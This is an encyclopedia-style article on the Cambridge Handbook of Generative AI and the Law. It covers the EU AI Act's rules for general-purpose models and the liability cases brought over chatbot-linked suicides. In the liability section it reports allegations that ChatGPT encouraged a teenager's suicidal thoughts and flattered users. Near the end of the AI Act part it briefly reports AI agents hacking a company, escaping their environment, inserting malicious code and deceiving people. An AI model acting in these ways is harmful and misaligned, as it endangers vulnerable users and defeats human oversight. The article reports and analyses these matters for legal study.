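# The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law (2025)

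## What the handbook is and what it covers

*The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law* (2025) is a collection of 26 chapters on how legal systems deal with generative AI, which produces content such as text, images, sound or code from patterns in its training data. Interest in the subject grew quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Lawyers then had to work out how existing rules on privacy, copyright, discrimination and liability applied to generative AI, and several governments began drafting new rules.

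Four legal scholars edited the book: Mimi Zou of the University of New South Wales in Sydney, Cristina Poncibò of the University of Turin, Martin Ebers of the University of Tartu in Estonia, and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. Cambridge University Press published it online on 8 August 2025. The contributors come from about fifteen countries and include computer scientists and engineers as well as lawyers.

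The handbook has four parts. Part I (chapters 1 to 5) gives the background, from the technology to its ethics and its effect on the art market. Part II (chapters 6 to 13) covers regulation in the European Union, the United States, China, Singapore and the G7, as well as technical standards and the contract terms that AI companies write. Part III (chapters 14 to 22) is the longest and covers specific fields of law one at a time. Part IV (chapters 23 to 26) covers the use of generative AI in legal work and public administration.

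Some catalogues list chapter titles that the authors later changed. For example, the University of Pennsylvania's library record lists Elana Zeide's chapter on US privacy as "Expanding the Privacy Paradigm", but it was published as "Generative AI and the Fundamental Limitations of US Privacy Law".

### The companion articles and the date of the text

Cambridge charges for many of the chapters and for the editors' *Preface* (2025), which summarises them. However, 13 of the handbook's 26 chapters have an open-access companion article by the same authors on the same subject. These articles appear in *Comparative Perspectives on the Regulation of Large Language Models* (2025), which Ebers and Poncibò guest-edited as the first themed issue of a new journal, *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*.

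A companion article is a good guide to its chapter but not a substitute for it, because their arguments can differ. Jerome De Cooman's chapter and companion article both address the problem of art buyers who cannot tell human work from machine work. The chapter, "Unnatural Selection?", takes a Darwinian view of how generative AI affects the economics of the art market. The article proposes a test for human authorship that draws on the EU's rules of origin, which determine which country a product comes from.

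The journal issue also helps to date the book. Eleven of its sixteen items went online on 6 January 2025, so they must have been finished in 2024. The latest sources cited in the handbook's opening chapter date from June 2024. The final manuscript of Riccardo de Caria's *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU*, held in the University of Turin's repository, has the date 17 January 2025 in its file name, and the abstract beside it still calls the EU's AI Act a "Proposal". Authors can make changes in proof, and de Caria did update the abstract before publication. Even so, it is safest to read the book as an account of the law in late 2024, some eight months before it came out. The contributors on EU law could work from the final text of the AI Act, adopted in June 2024, but had no experience of its enforcement.

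### How a language model produces text

In the opening chapter, *Generative AI* (2025), the computer scientist Tom Melham explains large language models, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, to readers without a technical background. The legal chapters depend on this chapter.

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or single letters in numerical form. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, most of it from the internet. Nobody has to label this text by hand, because the model predicts how a passage continues and the training software adjusts it to reduce the error between the prediction and the real continuation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released for early testing in 2020, was trained on around 500 billion tokens and has around 175 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Developers usually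 follow this with a shorter round of training on examples and human feedback, so that the model responds to instructions instead of merely continuing the text it receives.

The model generates an answer one token at a time. It takes the user's input (the prompt) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to generate the next token. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the next one, even if they are far back in the text.

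Raising a setting called temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often. In the standard formula, a temperature of T replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose that a model is continuing the text "The court dismissed the" and, at a temperature of 1, assigns 60% to "appeal", 30% to "claim" and 10% to "case". At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. At 0.5, they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. Because the model picks each word at random according to these probabilities, the same question can get different answers.

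Melham stresses that there is "no database of sentences inside the model" for it to look up. This explains hallucination, which is output that sounds confident but refers to people, events or things that do not exist. Each pass through the loop yields a plausible next token, and no step checks whether the resulting statement is true. Legal citations are an obvious danger because their regular pattern is easy to reproduce without a real case.

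In chapter 24, on legal services, Ebers gives figures on hallucination from a 2024 Stanford study that put more than 200,000 queries to GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. According to Andrew Bell (2025), in *Remarks on the launch*, Ebers reports hallucination rates of 69 to 88 percent on specific legal queries. Bell, who is Chief Justice of New South Wales, thinks these rates should cause alarm. That was justified in 2024, but all three models are now several generations old, and the rates are no guide to the systems that lawyers use at the end of 2026. The mechanism that Melham describes remains, though. One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software fetches documents from a chosen database and the model bases its answer on them. Melham presents it as a way to reduce hallucination, not to end it.

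Memorisation is the other technical fact with direct legal consequences. People can sometimes extract passages of the training text from a model almost word for word, which Melham notes has obvious implications for privacy and intellectual property. The model's parameters can reproduce these passages even though no file inside the model stores them. A court deciding whether a model contains a copy of a novel, or a regulator deciding whether it contains someone's personal data, therefore cannot settle the matter by searching for a stored document.

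Melham also warns that the organisation running a model can see whatever users type, and may keep it and use it to develop the service. This is a serious problem for lawyers, who owe their clients a duty of confidentiality. Melham mentions private systems built on open-source models as one way to avoid the problem.

### Models and the parties responsible for them

The legal debate uses a few more terms, some of which overlap. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. "General-purpose model" is the AI Act's legal category for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The two labels often apply to the same model, but only "general-purpose model" has legal consequences in the EU. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020,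 but better models overtook it within a few years. The term "frontier model" comes from policy debates and is not a category in the AI Act.

A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it under its own authority. If a law firm buys access to a chatbot and lets its staff draft letters with it, the chatbot's developer is the provider and the firm is the deployer. Harm often results from what both of them did, and the chapters on liability are largely about how to divide responsibility between them.

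### Privacy, discrimination, manipulation and the courts

In chapter 15, Hannah Ruschemeier covers data protection. The editorial *Comparative perspectives on the regulation of large language models* (Poncibò and Ebers, 2025) summarises the companion article as a list of conflicts between language models and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a defined purpose, and people can ask to see their data or have it erased. But developers gather text in bulk for broad purposes, and they cannot easily guarantee that one person's data has been removed from the resulting model.

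In chapter 16, Zeide faces nearly the reverse problem, because the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute for generative AI to conflict with. Zeide criticises the patchwork of narrower laws, especially their reliance on telling people about data collection and leaving the choice to them. Zeide proposes treating privacy as a public good, with safeguards that apply before harm occurs, but considers this unlikely to happen soon because of political polarisation, strong constitutional protection for speech and a tradition of letting companies innovate without asking permission.

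In *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025), De Caria concludes that the AI Act's provisions on discrimination hardly overlap with its provisions on generative models. Discriminatory output therefore remains lawful unless earlier EU law prohibited it, even when a machine can produce it in any quantity. Competition law has its own chapter, Sylvia Papadopoulos's "Redefining Rivalry".

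Two chapters are about manipulation. Poncibò's "Regulating Hypersuasion" (chapter 20) defines its subject as "highly sophisticated and personalized forms of persuasion enabled by AI systems". Stefano Faraoni's "Why Generative AI Is Not Cyrano de Bergerac" (chapter 4) illustrates the idea by comparing a canteen that nudges customers by putting the salad in front of the sweets with an AI system that can rearrange an entire virtual shop to suit each customer's cognitive biases. Faraoni argues that EU law deals with manipulation by deception but misses some forms that involve no deception, and that the EU should redraft its legislation to cover them. This position is more demanding than that of de Caria, who doubted in an earlier abstract that new rules on discrimination were necessary.

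In chapter 21, Patrick O'Malley writes for company directors. O'Malley argues that boards can no longer avoid AI and that directors need to know enough about current products to judge where they are useful and where they are too risky. One example is a US lawsuit in which investors alleged that a company had overstated how well its AI security products detected knives and guns.

In chapter 25, *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), Zou and Ellen Lefley ask whether human rights law guarantees a human judge. Article 6 protects the right to a fair trial, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to apply to AI judges. They therefore base their argument on human dignity, which they treat as a principle for interpreting the Convention that includes protection from dehumanisation. If a machine decides a case, the person may go unheard and may receive neither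 human judgement nor empathy. Zou and Lefley conclude that Article 6 "strongly suggests" keeping human judges at the core of the process, which appears to leave room for AI to do supporting work.

The chapters on other jurisdictions are useful mainly for contrast. Lu Zhang and Zou find that China's 2023 interim rules, which require providers of public-facing services to control content, are in tension with the government's aim of growing the industry. Jason Grant Allen and Jane Loo cover Singapore's more adaptive approach. Sophie Weerts compares how the United States and the EU control government's own use of the technology and finds four methods, ranging from direct commands to supervised experiments.

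### Reception

The only substantial review so far appears to be by the same Chief Justice Bell. Bell (2025), in *Book Review*, calls the handbook an "outstanding resource" that is "more discursive than it is dogmatic", meaning as praise that it informs readers and makes them think rather than defending a thesis. Bell singles out the chapter on company directors, and credits Beatrice Panattoni's chapter on criminal law with foresight for listing encouragement of self-harm among the things a chatbot might produce. In August 2025, the month the handbook was published, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI on allegations of that kind. Bell also cautions readers about Part II, because some of the rules it covers had already changed since publication.

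Bell's review is not independent, because the Chief Justice also launched the book on 28 October 2025. Much of the review repeats the launch speech word for word, and it appeared in the law journal of the University of New South Wales, where Zou teaches. Bell recommends the book for its range and clarity but does not test the legal arguments of individual chapters against objections. The recommendation still carries some weight, because Bell is no enthusiast for the technology and has urged courts to "hasten slowly" with it. A separate launch in Cambridge, advertised on the Minderoo Centre for Technology & Democracy's *Book Launch* page, was a conversation with Zou. No independent or critical review seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

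At the Sydney launch, Bell also predicted that the book would not have a second edition because its subject is changing so quickly.

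## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the treatment of frontier risk

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and sorted AI systems by how people would use them and how much harm could follow. The final Act keeps this scheme, and the Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal but carry heavy duties. Chatbots usually count as limited risk, where the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems pose minimal risk and face no new rules.

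### Why general-purpose models did not fit

This scheme works only if someone can name a system's purpose. A large language model can write a poem, rank job applicants or explain a blood test, and its developer cannot know in advance which of these a customer will want. In a companion article, *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025) calls this a fracture in the Act's design. The lists of banned and high-risk practices depend on a system's use or intended use, so a model with no particular use fits neither. The duties have the same weakness, because a company cannot easily plan for the risks of tasks nobody foresaw.

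The supply chain also made it hard for legislators to decide whom to regulate. Many products run on a small number of models, so a bias or security flaw in one model can spread to everything other companies build on it. A model's developer cannot prepare for every possible use, and trying to would be very expensive. The companies that adapt the model know what they want it for, but they often lack the information and expertise to check it.

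The final Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and pass information to companies that build on it. A company that puts the model to a high-risk use takes on the duties for that use. For example, under Article 25, a firm that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it did not develop the underlying model.

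### What Articles 51 to 55 added

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, on the assumption that the information is already public. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because an open licence does not show what the model was trained on.

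Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, even if they release the models under an open licence. Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes such capabilities if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also decide to put a model in the category, including after an alert from its scientific advisers. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

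A common rule of thumb gives the computation used in training as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its training run is 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

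This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Melham's chapter *Generative AI* gives a higher figure of around 500 billion tokens, which is close to the size of OpenAI's whole dataset. That would give 5.25 × 10^23 FLOP, about a nineteenth of the threshold. A model of GPT-3's size would reach the threshold after training on about 9.5 trillion tokens.

This test is attractive because a developer can apply it before the model is finished, when nobody can measure what the model can do. But computation is only a proxy for capability. Melham notes that some small language models are remarkably capable at specific tasks, and a fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary models as training runs grow.

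### Pagallo's second sorcerer's apprentice

The handbook's main critic of these rules is Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin. He wrote chapter 6, *LLMs Meet the AI Act* (2025), and a companion article, *LLMs meet the AI Act* (2025), with a nearly identical abstract. Both titles refer to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who starts a spell and cannot stop it. The apprentice most obviously stands for AI developers, and the companion article argues that lawmakers may be a second apprentice, because bad regulation can make a technology's problems worse.

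Pagallo begins with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should apply in the same way whatever technology people use, and gives the GDPR as an example. A neutral law is less likely to go out of date, and the Commission's 2021 draft promised a definition of AI that would be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". After ChatGPT was released, the European Parliament proposed amendments in June 2023 that used the term "foundation model" 62 times. The compromise that followed replaced this term with "general-purpose AI model" and added definitions of high-impact capabilities, systemic risk and general-purpose AI systems, which makes five definitions including that of an AI system itself. According to Pagallo, neutrality had disappeared by then, and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models looks like "a legal monster".

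Pagallo expects constant revision as a result, and gives two precedents. The EU passed a directive on electronic money in 2000, but services such as PayPal soon made it obsolete, and legislators replaced it in 2009. Rules from 2008 left small drones to national authorities, which led to fragmented regulation, so the EU adopted common rules in 2018. Pagallo thinks the AI Act will need amendment sooner, and points to the review of its banned and high-risk practices due by August 2027.

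The claim about neutrality is only half right, because the Act became more neutral for AI systems in general during the negotiations. The 2021 draft defined AI by listing programming techniques in an annex, which Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell criticises as a threat to neutrality. The final definition dropped the list and describes what AI systems do, following wording from the OECD. The Act became less neutral where legislators singled out general-purpose models and wrote a threshold measured in FLOP into the law.

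Pagallo also overstates the reach of the 10^25 FLOP threshold by writing that the law presumes high-impact capabilities in "all LLMs, such as GPT-4". GPT-3 is an LLM, but it was trained with less compute than that. Pagallo estimates that GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, so legislators seem to have set the threshold near the best model of 2023.

This number will certainly become outdated, but the Commission can change it without a new Act. It can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers granted by the legislators. Pagallo discusses such powers in general and lists six articles that grant the Commission delegated or implementing powers, but omits the power over the threshold. That power weakens the argument where it looks strongest. The definition of high-impact capabilities also adjusts automatically as technology advances, because it compares each model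 with the most advanced ones available. Companies would still have to keep up with a changing threshold, but this is much less disruptive than reopening the whole Act.

The article's diagnosis is stronger than its remedies. According to its abstract, it offers ways to avoid continuous amendment, but the conclusion leaves open which legal technique would achieve this for the AI Act.

### The code of practice and the start of enforcement

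The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A month earlier, the Commission had published a code of practice, which independent experts drafted to show providers how to comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show compliance another way. Much of the technical detail is therefore in a document that the EU can update without amending the Act, which is another partial answer to Pagallo.

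The Commission could not fine providers for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

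The AI Office used these powers quickly. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Some companies had already acted. OpenAI, for example, is publishing summaries of its training data, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

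It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but they suggest a large gap. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that critics were still faulting the Commission in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

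### The digital omnibus

The first substantial revision of the Act came even sooner than Pagallo expected. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. The Parliament and the Council adopted the part on AI as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July.

The omnibus changed 36 articles and inserted six, according to *EU AI Act*, a reference guide from the company Holistic AI. The original Act had 113 articles, so legislators amended nearly a third of them within two years of publication. By comparison, the directive on electronic money lasted nine years and the drone rules ten. The revision came a year before the review that Pagallo expected to start the process.

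The substance of the changes fits the prediction less well, because the largest change is a delay. Holistic AI's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment moved back by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. The Commission had linked its proposed delay to the readiness of technical standards, which companies need in order to show that they comply. Pagallo mentions standards as a problem, but mainly argues that new technology will overtake the law's definitions, which is a different kind of failure from late standards.

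The omnibus did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as another law firm's summary, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, confirms. The "legal monster" kept to its timetable, while the older rules on high-risk uses, which follow the approach Pagallo prefers, were delayed. One amendment supports Pagallo's view more directly. From December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, an abuse of generative AI that the original list of prohibitions did not cover.

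Some critics think the EU has revised the Act too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time, because the excessive demands on high-risk systems remain. Pagallo was right that the Act would soon change, but the evidence so far does not show that the rules for general-purpose models caused the change.

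### China and the G7

China chose narrower rules that it could write faster. In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang (2025) explain that regulators took about three months to get from a first draft to the Interim Measures of July 2023, the world's first binding rules specifically on generative AI. The measures cover only services for the public in China and mainly regulate content. They treat a chatbot's provider as the producer of whatever the chatbot generates. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or adjust the model and report the incident. Services that could influence public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Zou and Zhang criticise the measures for putting the same duties on the developer of a foundation model and a company that builds an application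 with it. They propose lighter rules for developers and exemptions from liability for providers that take specified precautions. They expected a comprehensive AI law to take several years. In the meantime, China has continued to issue separate rules, such as those on labelling, which were still drafts when Zou and Zhang wrote and have applied since September 2025.

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, relies on voluntary commitments. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe a framework from December 2023 with 12 guiding principles and a code of conduct that turns 11 of them into instructions for developers. The framework applies to "the most advanced AI systems" without rigidly defining them, so there is no threshold to update. No authority can fine a company for ignoring it. The handbook's chapter on the process,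 *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2025), proposes a shared vocabulary, better risk management and ways for people to seek redress for harm. The process has since gained a reporting system. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists the organisations that published the first reports in April 2025. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school, so taking part doesn't show that an organisation develops advanced models.

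### What the handbook says about frontier risk

None of the handbook's 26 chapter titles mentions frontier models or catastrophic risk. The subject comes up only briefly in the openly available chapters and companion articles.

Melham's opening chapter mentions the risk that artificial superintelligence "could lead to the extinction of humanity", then turns to hallucination and confidentiality, two risks with a technical aspect that users should bear in mind. This is reasonable for a short technical introduction, but the later chapters on regulation do not appear to discuss extinction risk.

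Pagallo gives the risk of extinction from AI about a paragraph. In May 2023 a group of business leaders and experts, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pagallo accepts that some of these risks are real but finds the source of the warning unconvincing at times, since Altman warned of extinction while OpenAI carried on with business as usual. This is a fair point about Altman's consistency, but it doesn't affect how likely the danger is, and not all the signatories were selling AI. Pagallo's own survey of risks follows a 2021 list of six categories (discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, excessive trust in AI, and environmental damage), which does not include loss of human control.

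Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. In one sentence, the article cites 2023 research on the possibility that models will develop behaviour aimed at circumventing human control, or will pretend to be human. It does so to show that unpredictable systems make it hard to assign liability. Preventing such behaviour is outside the article's subject.

The code of practice gives these risks far more weight. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk, and providers that sign it commit to assessing four risks in particular:

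- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The chapters by Poncibò and Faraoni cover manipulation well, although they treat it mainly as a matter of protecting individuals. The openly available texts mention the other three risks only in passing. For example, Pagallo notes that a 2023 US executive order called for an assessment of biosecurity risks, but does not discuss the risks themselves.

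The code appeared after the handbook's contributors had finished writing, but they did have the AI Act. Recital 110 of the Act already mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of human control and models that copy themselves. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell's summary of the recital includes threats to public health, democracy and critical sectors but leaves out those four risks. Although the summary does not claim to be complete, a reader who relied on it would not learn that in 2024 EU legislators had considered the risk of losing control of a model.

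Stan reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later cited cases from that summer in which AI agents had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people. Virkkunen said talks were under way in forums including the G7.

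## Who is liable when a generative model does harm

The AI Act sets duties to prevent harm, but it has no rules on who must compensate victims. That is left to liability law, most of which is far older than generative AI. Three chapters of the handbook cover liability: Peter Henderson's on the United States, Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell's on the EU, and Beatrice Panattoni's on criminal law. Eighteen days after the book came out, two parents in California filed a lawsuit that tests the analysis in all three.

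### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing.

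*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed on 26 August, makes seven claims against OpenAI, Sam Altman and others. The most important are for strict product liability and negligence. Strict liability doesn't require proof of fault, but Adam Raine's parents would have to show that ChatGPT had a defective design or inadequate warnings and that this caused his death. For negligence, they would also have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The remaining claims are for unfair competition, wrongful death and the losses Adam could have sued for had he lived. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* keeps the same seven claims.

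OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer to the court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use.

The case has moved slowly. Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), dated 3 February, joined it with eleven other cases about ChatGPT and paused them all until the courts assigned a judge to the group. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. In August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)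 reports. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no ruling on the Raines' claims and no trial date. Four more people sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the group, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### Henderson's four obstacles

In the chapter *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), Henderson argues that it is hard to hold the developers and deployers of foundation models responsible under US law. The abstract gives four reasons, which are scienter requirements, difficulties of proof, constitutional protection for speech, and legal challenges to agencies' authority over AI. Henderson thinks all four can be overcome, but only after "protracted battles over liability". Raine has gone fifteen months without a ruling on the claims, which supports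 this view.

Scienter is the knowledge or intent that some laws require before a defendant is liable. It is hard to show here because nobody at OpenAI wrote the messages that Adam Raine received. His parents' main claims, strict liability and negligence, largely avoid this difficulty because neither depends on intent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reports that families in four of the other coordinated cases rely on negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness in itself. Their claims are harder to prove because the statute they cite, California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, requires intent.

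Proof is a bigger difficulty for the Raines. Unlike most people suing over a product, they have a written record of what it did. But the chat logs cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had designed ChatGPT differently. The model's replies are partly random, so nobody can rerun the conversations exactly, and no experiment can establish how a particular teenager would have reacted to other replies. OpenAI targets this weakness by arguing that the danger existed before ChatGPT.

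The 100 referrals to help are less useful to OpenAI than they first appear, because they suggest that it had foreseen conversations of this kind. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument would be much harder to make in Raine if the parents can prove that OpenAI's software flagged their son's messages.

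### Free speech and the Garcia ruling

The best-known ruling on free speech and chatbots comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, the company compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, and argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive speech. It also argued that product liability does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas".

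In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's outputs were speech, so the company could have raised the argument again later. She treated the app as a product only where Garcia complained about its design, not the ideas it expressed. Some accounts make the ruling sound more decisive than it was. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, summarises it as a finding that a chatbot's outputs are not protected speech because no human intended them. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* makes a similar claim in its headline. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the decision.

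The ruling helps the Raines, but it does not bind a California court. A California precedent is less helpful to them. In the litigation over social media and young people's mental health, a state court decided that the platforms were not "products" under product liability law. It still allowed a negligence claim to go ahead, finding that neither federal immunity nor the First Amendment barred it. If Schulman followed that approach, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims and would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

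The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases have tried to keep the focus on design. Their petition to join the cases lists features they say foster dependency, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to flatter the user. This is a sensible strategy after Garcia, but a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its content, because a flattering design does harm only through the sentences it produces.

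Henderson's point about agencies' authority matters for prevention, though it does not directly affect private lawsuits. A regulator without clear legal powers cannot easily act before someone is hurt. State governments have responded by going to court themselves. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. The October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. Such deception claims need no new rule from a federal agency, but they still come after the harm.

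### The case for negligence

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, takes a more optimistic view of what US courts can do with existing law. It defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, whereas much earlier scholarship preferred other regimes, including strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that a flexible test of reasonable care suits these models better than rules built for consumer products, because one model can be a tutor, a programmer and a confidant. Negligence also gives more weight to the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people, which a developer does not capture in its profits.

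Applying the test in Raine would mean asking what OpenAI could have done and how much of a burden that would have been. The parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is right, the precaution would have been technically easy. OpenAI could reply that cutting off a suicidal person also carries risks, and a jury would have to weigh the two arguments.

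Ramakrishnan proposes that courts make two changes to negligence law. The first would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. The second, a "malfunction doctrine", would let a plaintiff go before a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

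The malfunction doctrine fits the Raines' allegations well, because a person who deliberately encouraged a teenager's suicide would be committing a crime in California. It would deal with scienter and part of the problem of proof, sparing the Raines a fight over OpenAI's internal decisions. But the doctrine concerns carelessness, so they would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the death, which is the hardest part of this case and the point OpenAI disputes most strongly.

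Ramakrishnan also acknowledges that liability has limits, because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society depends on them to find. In Raine, for example, the flagged messages may become some of the strongest evidence against OpenAI, while a company that had never monitored for self-harm would have had no flags to disclose. Ramakrishnan concludes that the United States urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers look for risks properly.

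### The EU's two directives

In October 2020, the European Parliament recommended a single regulation with strict liability for high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for the rest, as Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell recounts. The Commission chose a more modest plan and proposed two directives in September 2022.

One proposal was a revision of the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims that depend on fault. Fault rules are mostly national, so this draft left them in place and dealt only with evidence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. A breach of the AI Act could have helped a claimant benefit from that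 presumption. The two directives were meant to complement each other. People injured by a defective product would use the strict liability rules, and victims of other kinds of harm would get help with proof under national law.

Of the two proposed EU liability directives, only the revised Product Liability Directive became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The abstract of Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell's chapter, *Mapping Generative AI Liability Cases in the EU Legal Framework* (2025), still treats it as a pending draft. Half of what the chapter covers had therefore lost most of its practical importance by the time the book came out.

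Under the revised directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and one factor is its reasonably foreseeable use. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell doubts that this test suits general-purpose models any better than the AI Act's risk levels do. People may have no settled expectations about the models' safety, and unexpected outputs also make it harder to show what caused the harm. The article therefore supports other scholars' proposal that courts look mainly at how well the company monitors its system for unexpected outputs.

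### The same facts under the revised directive

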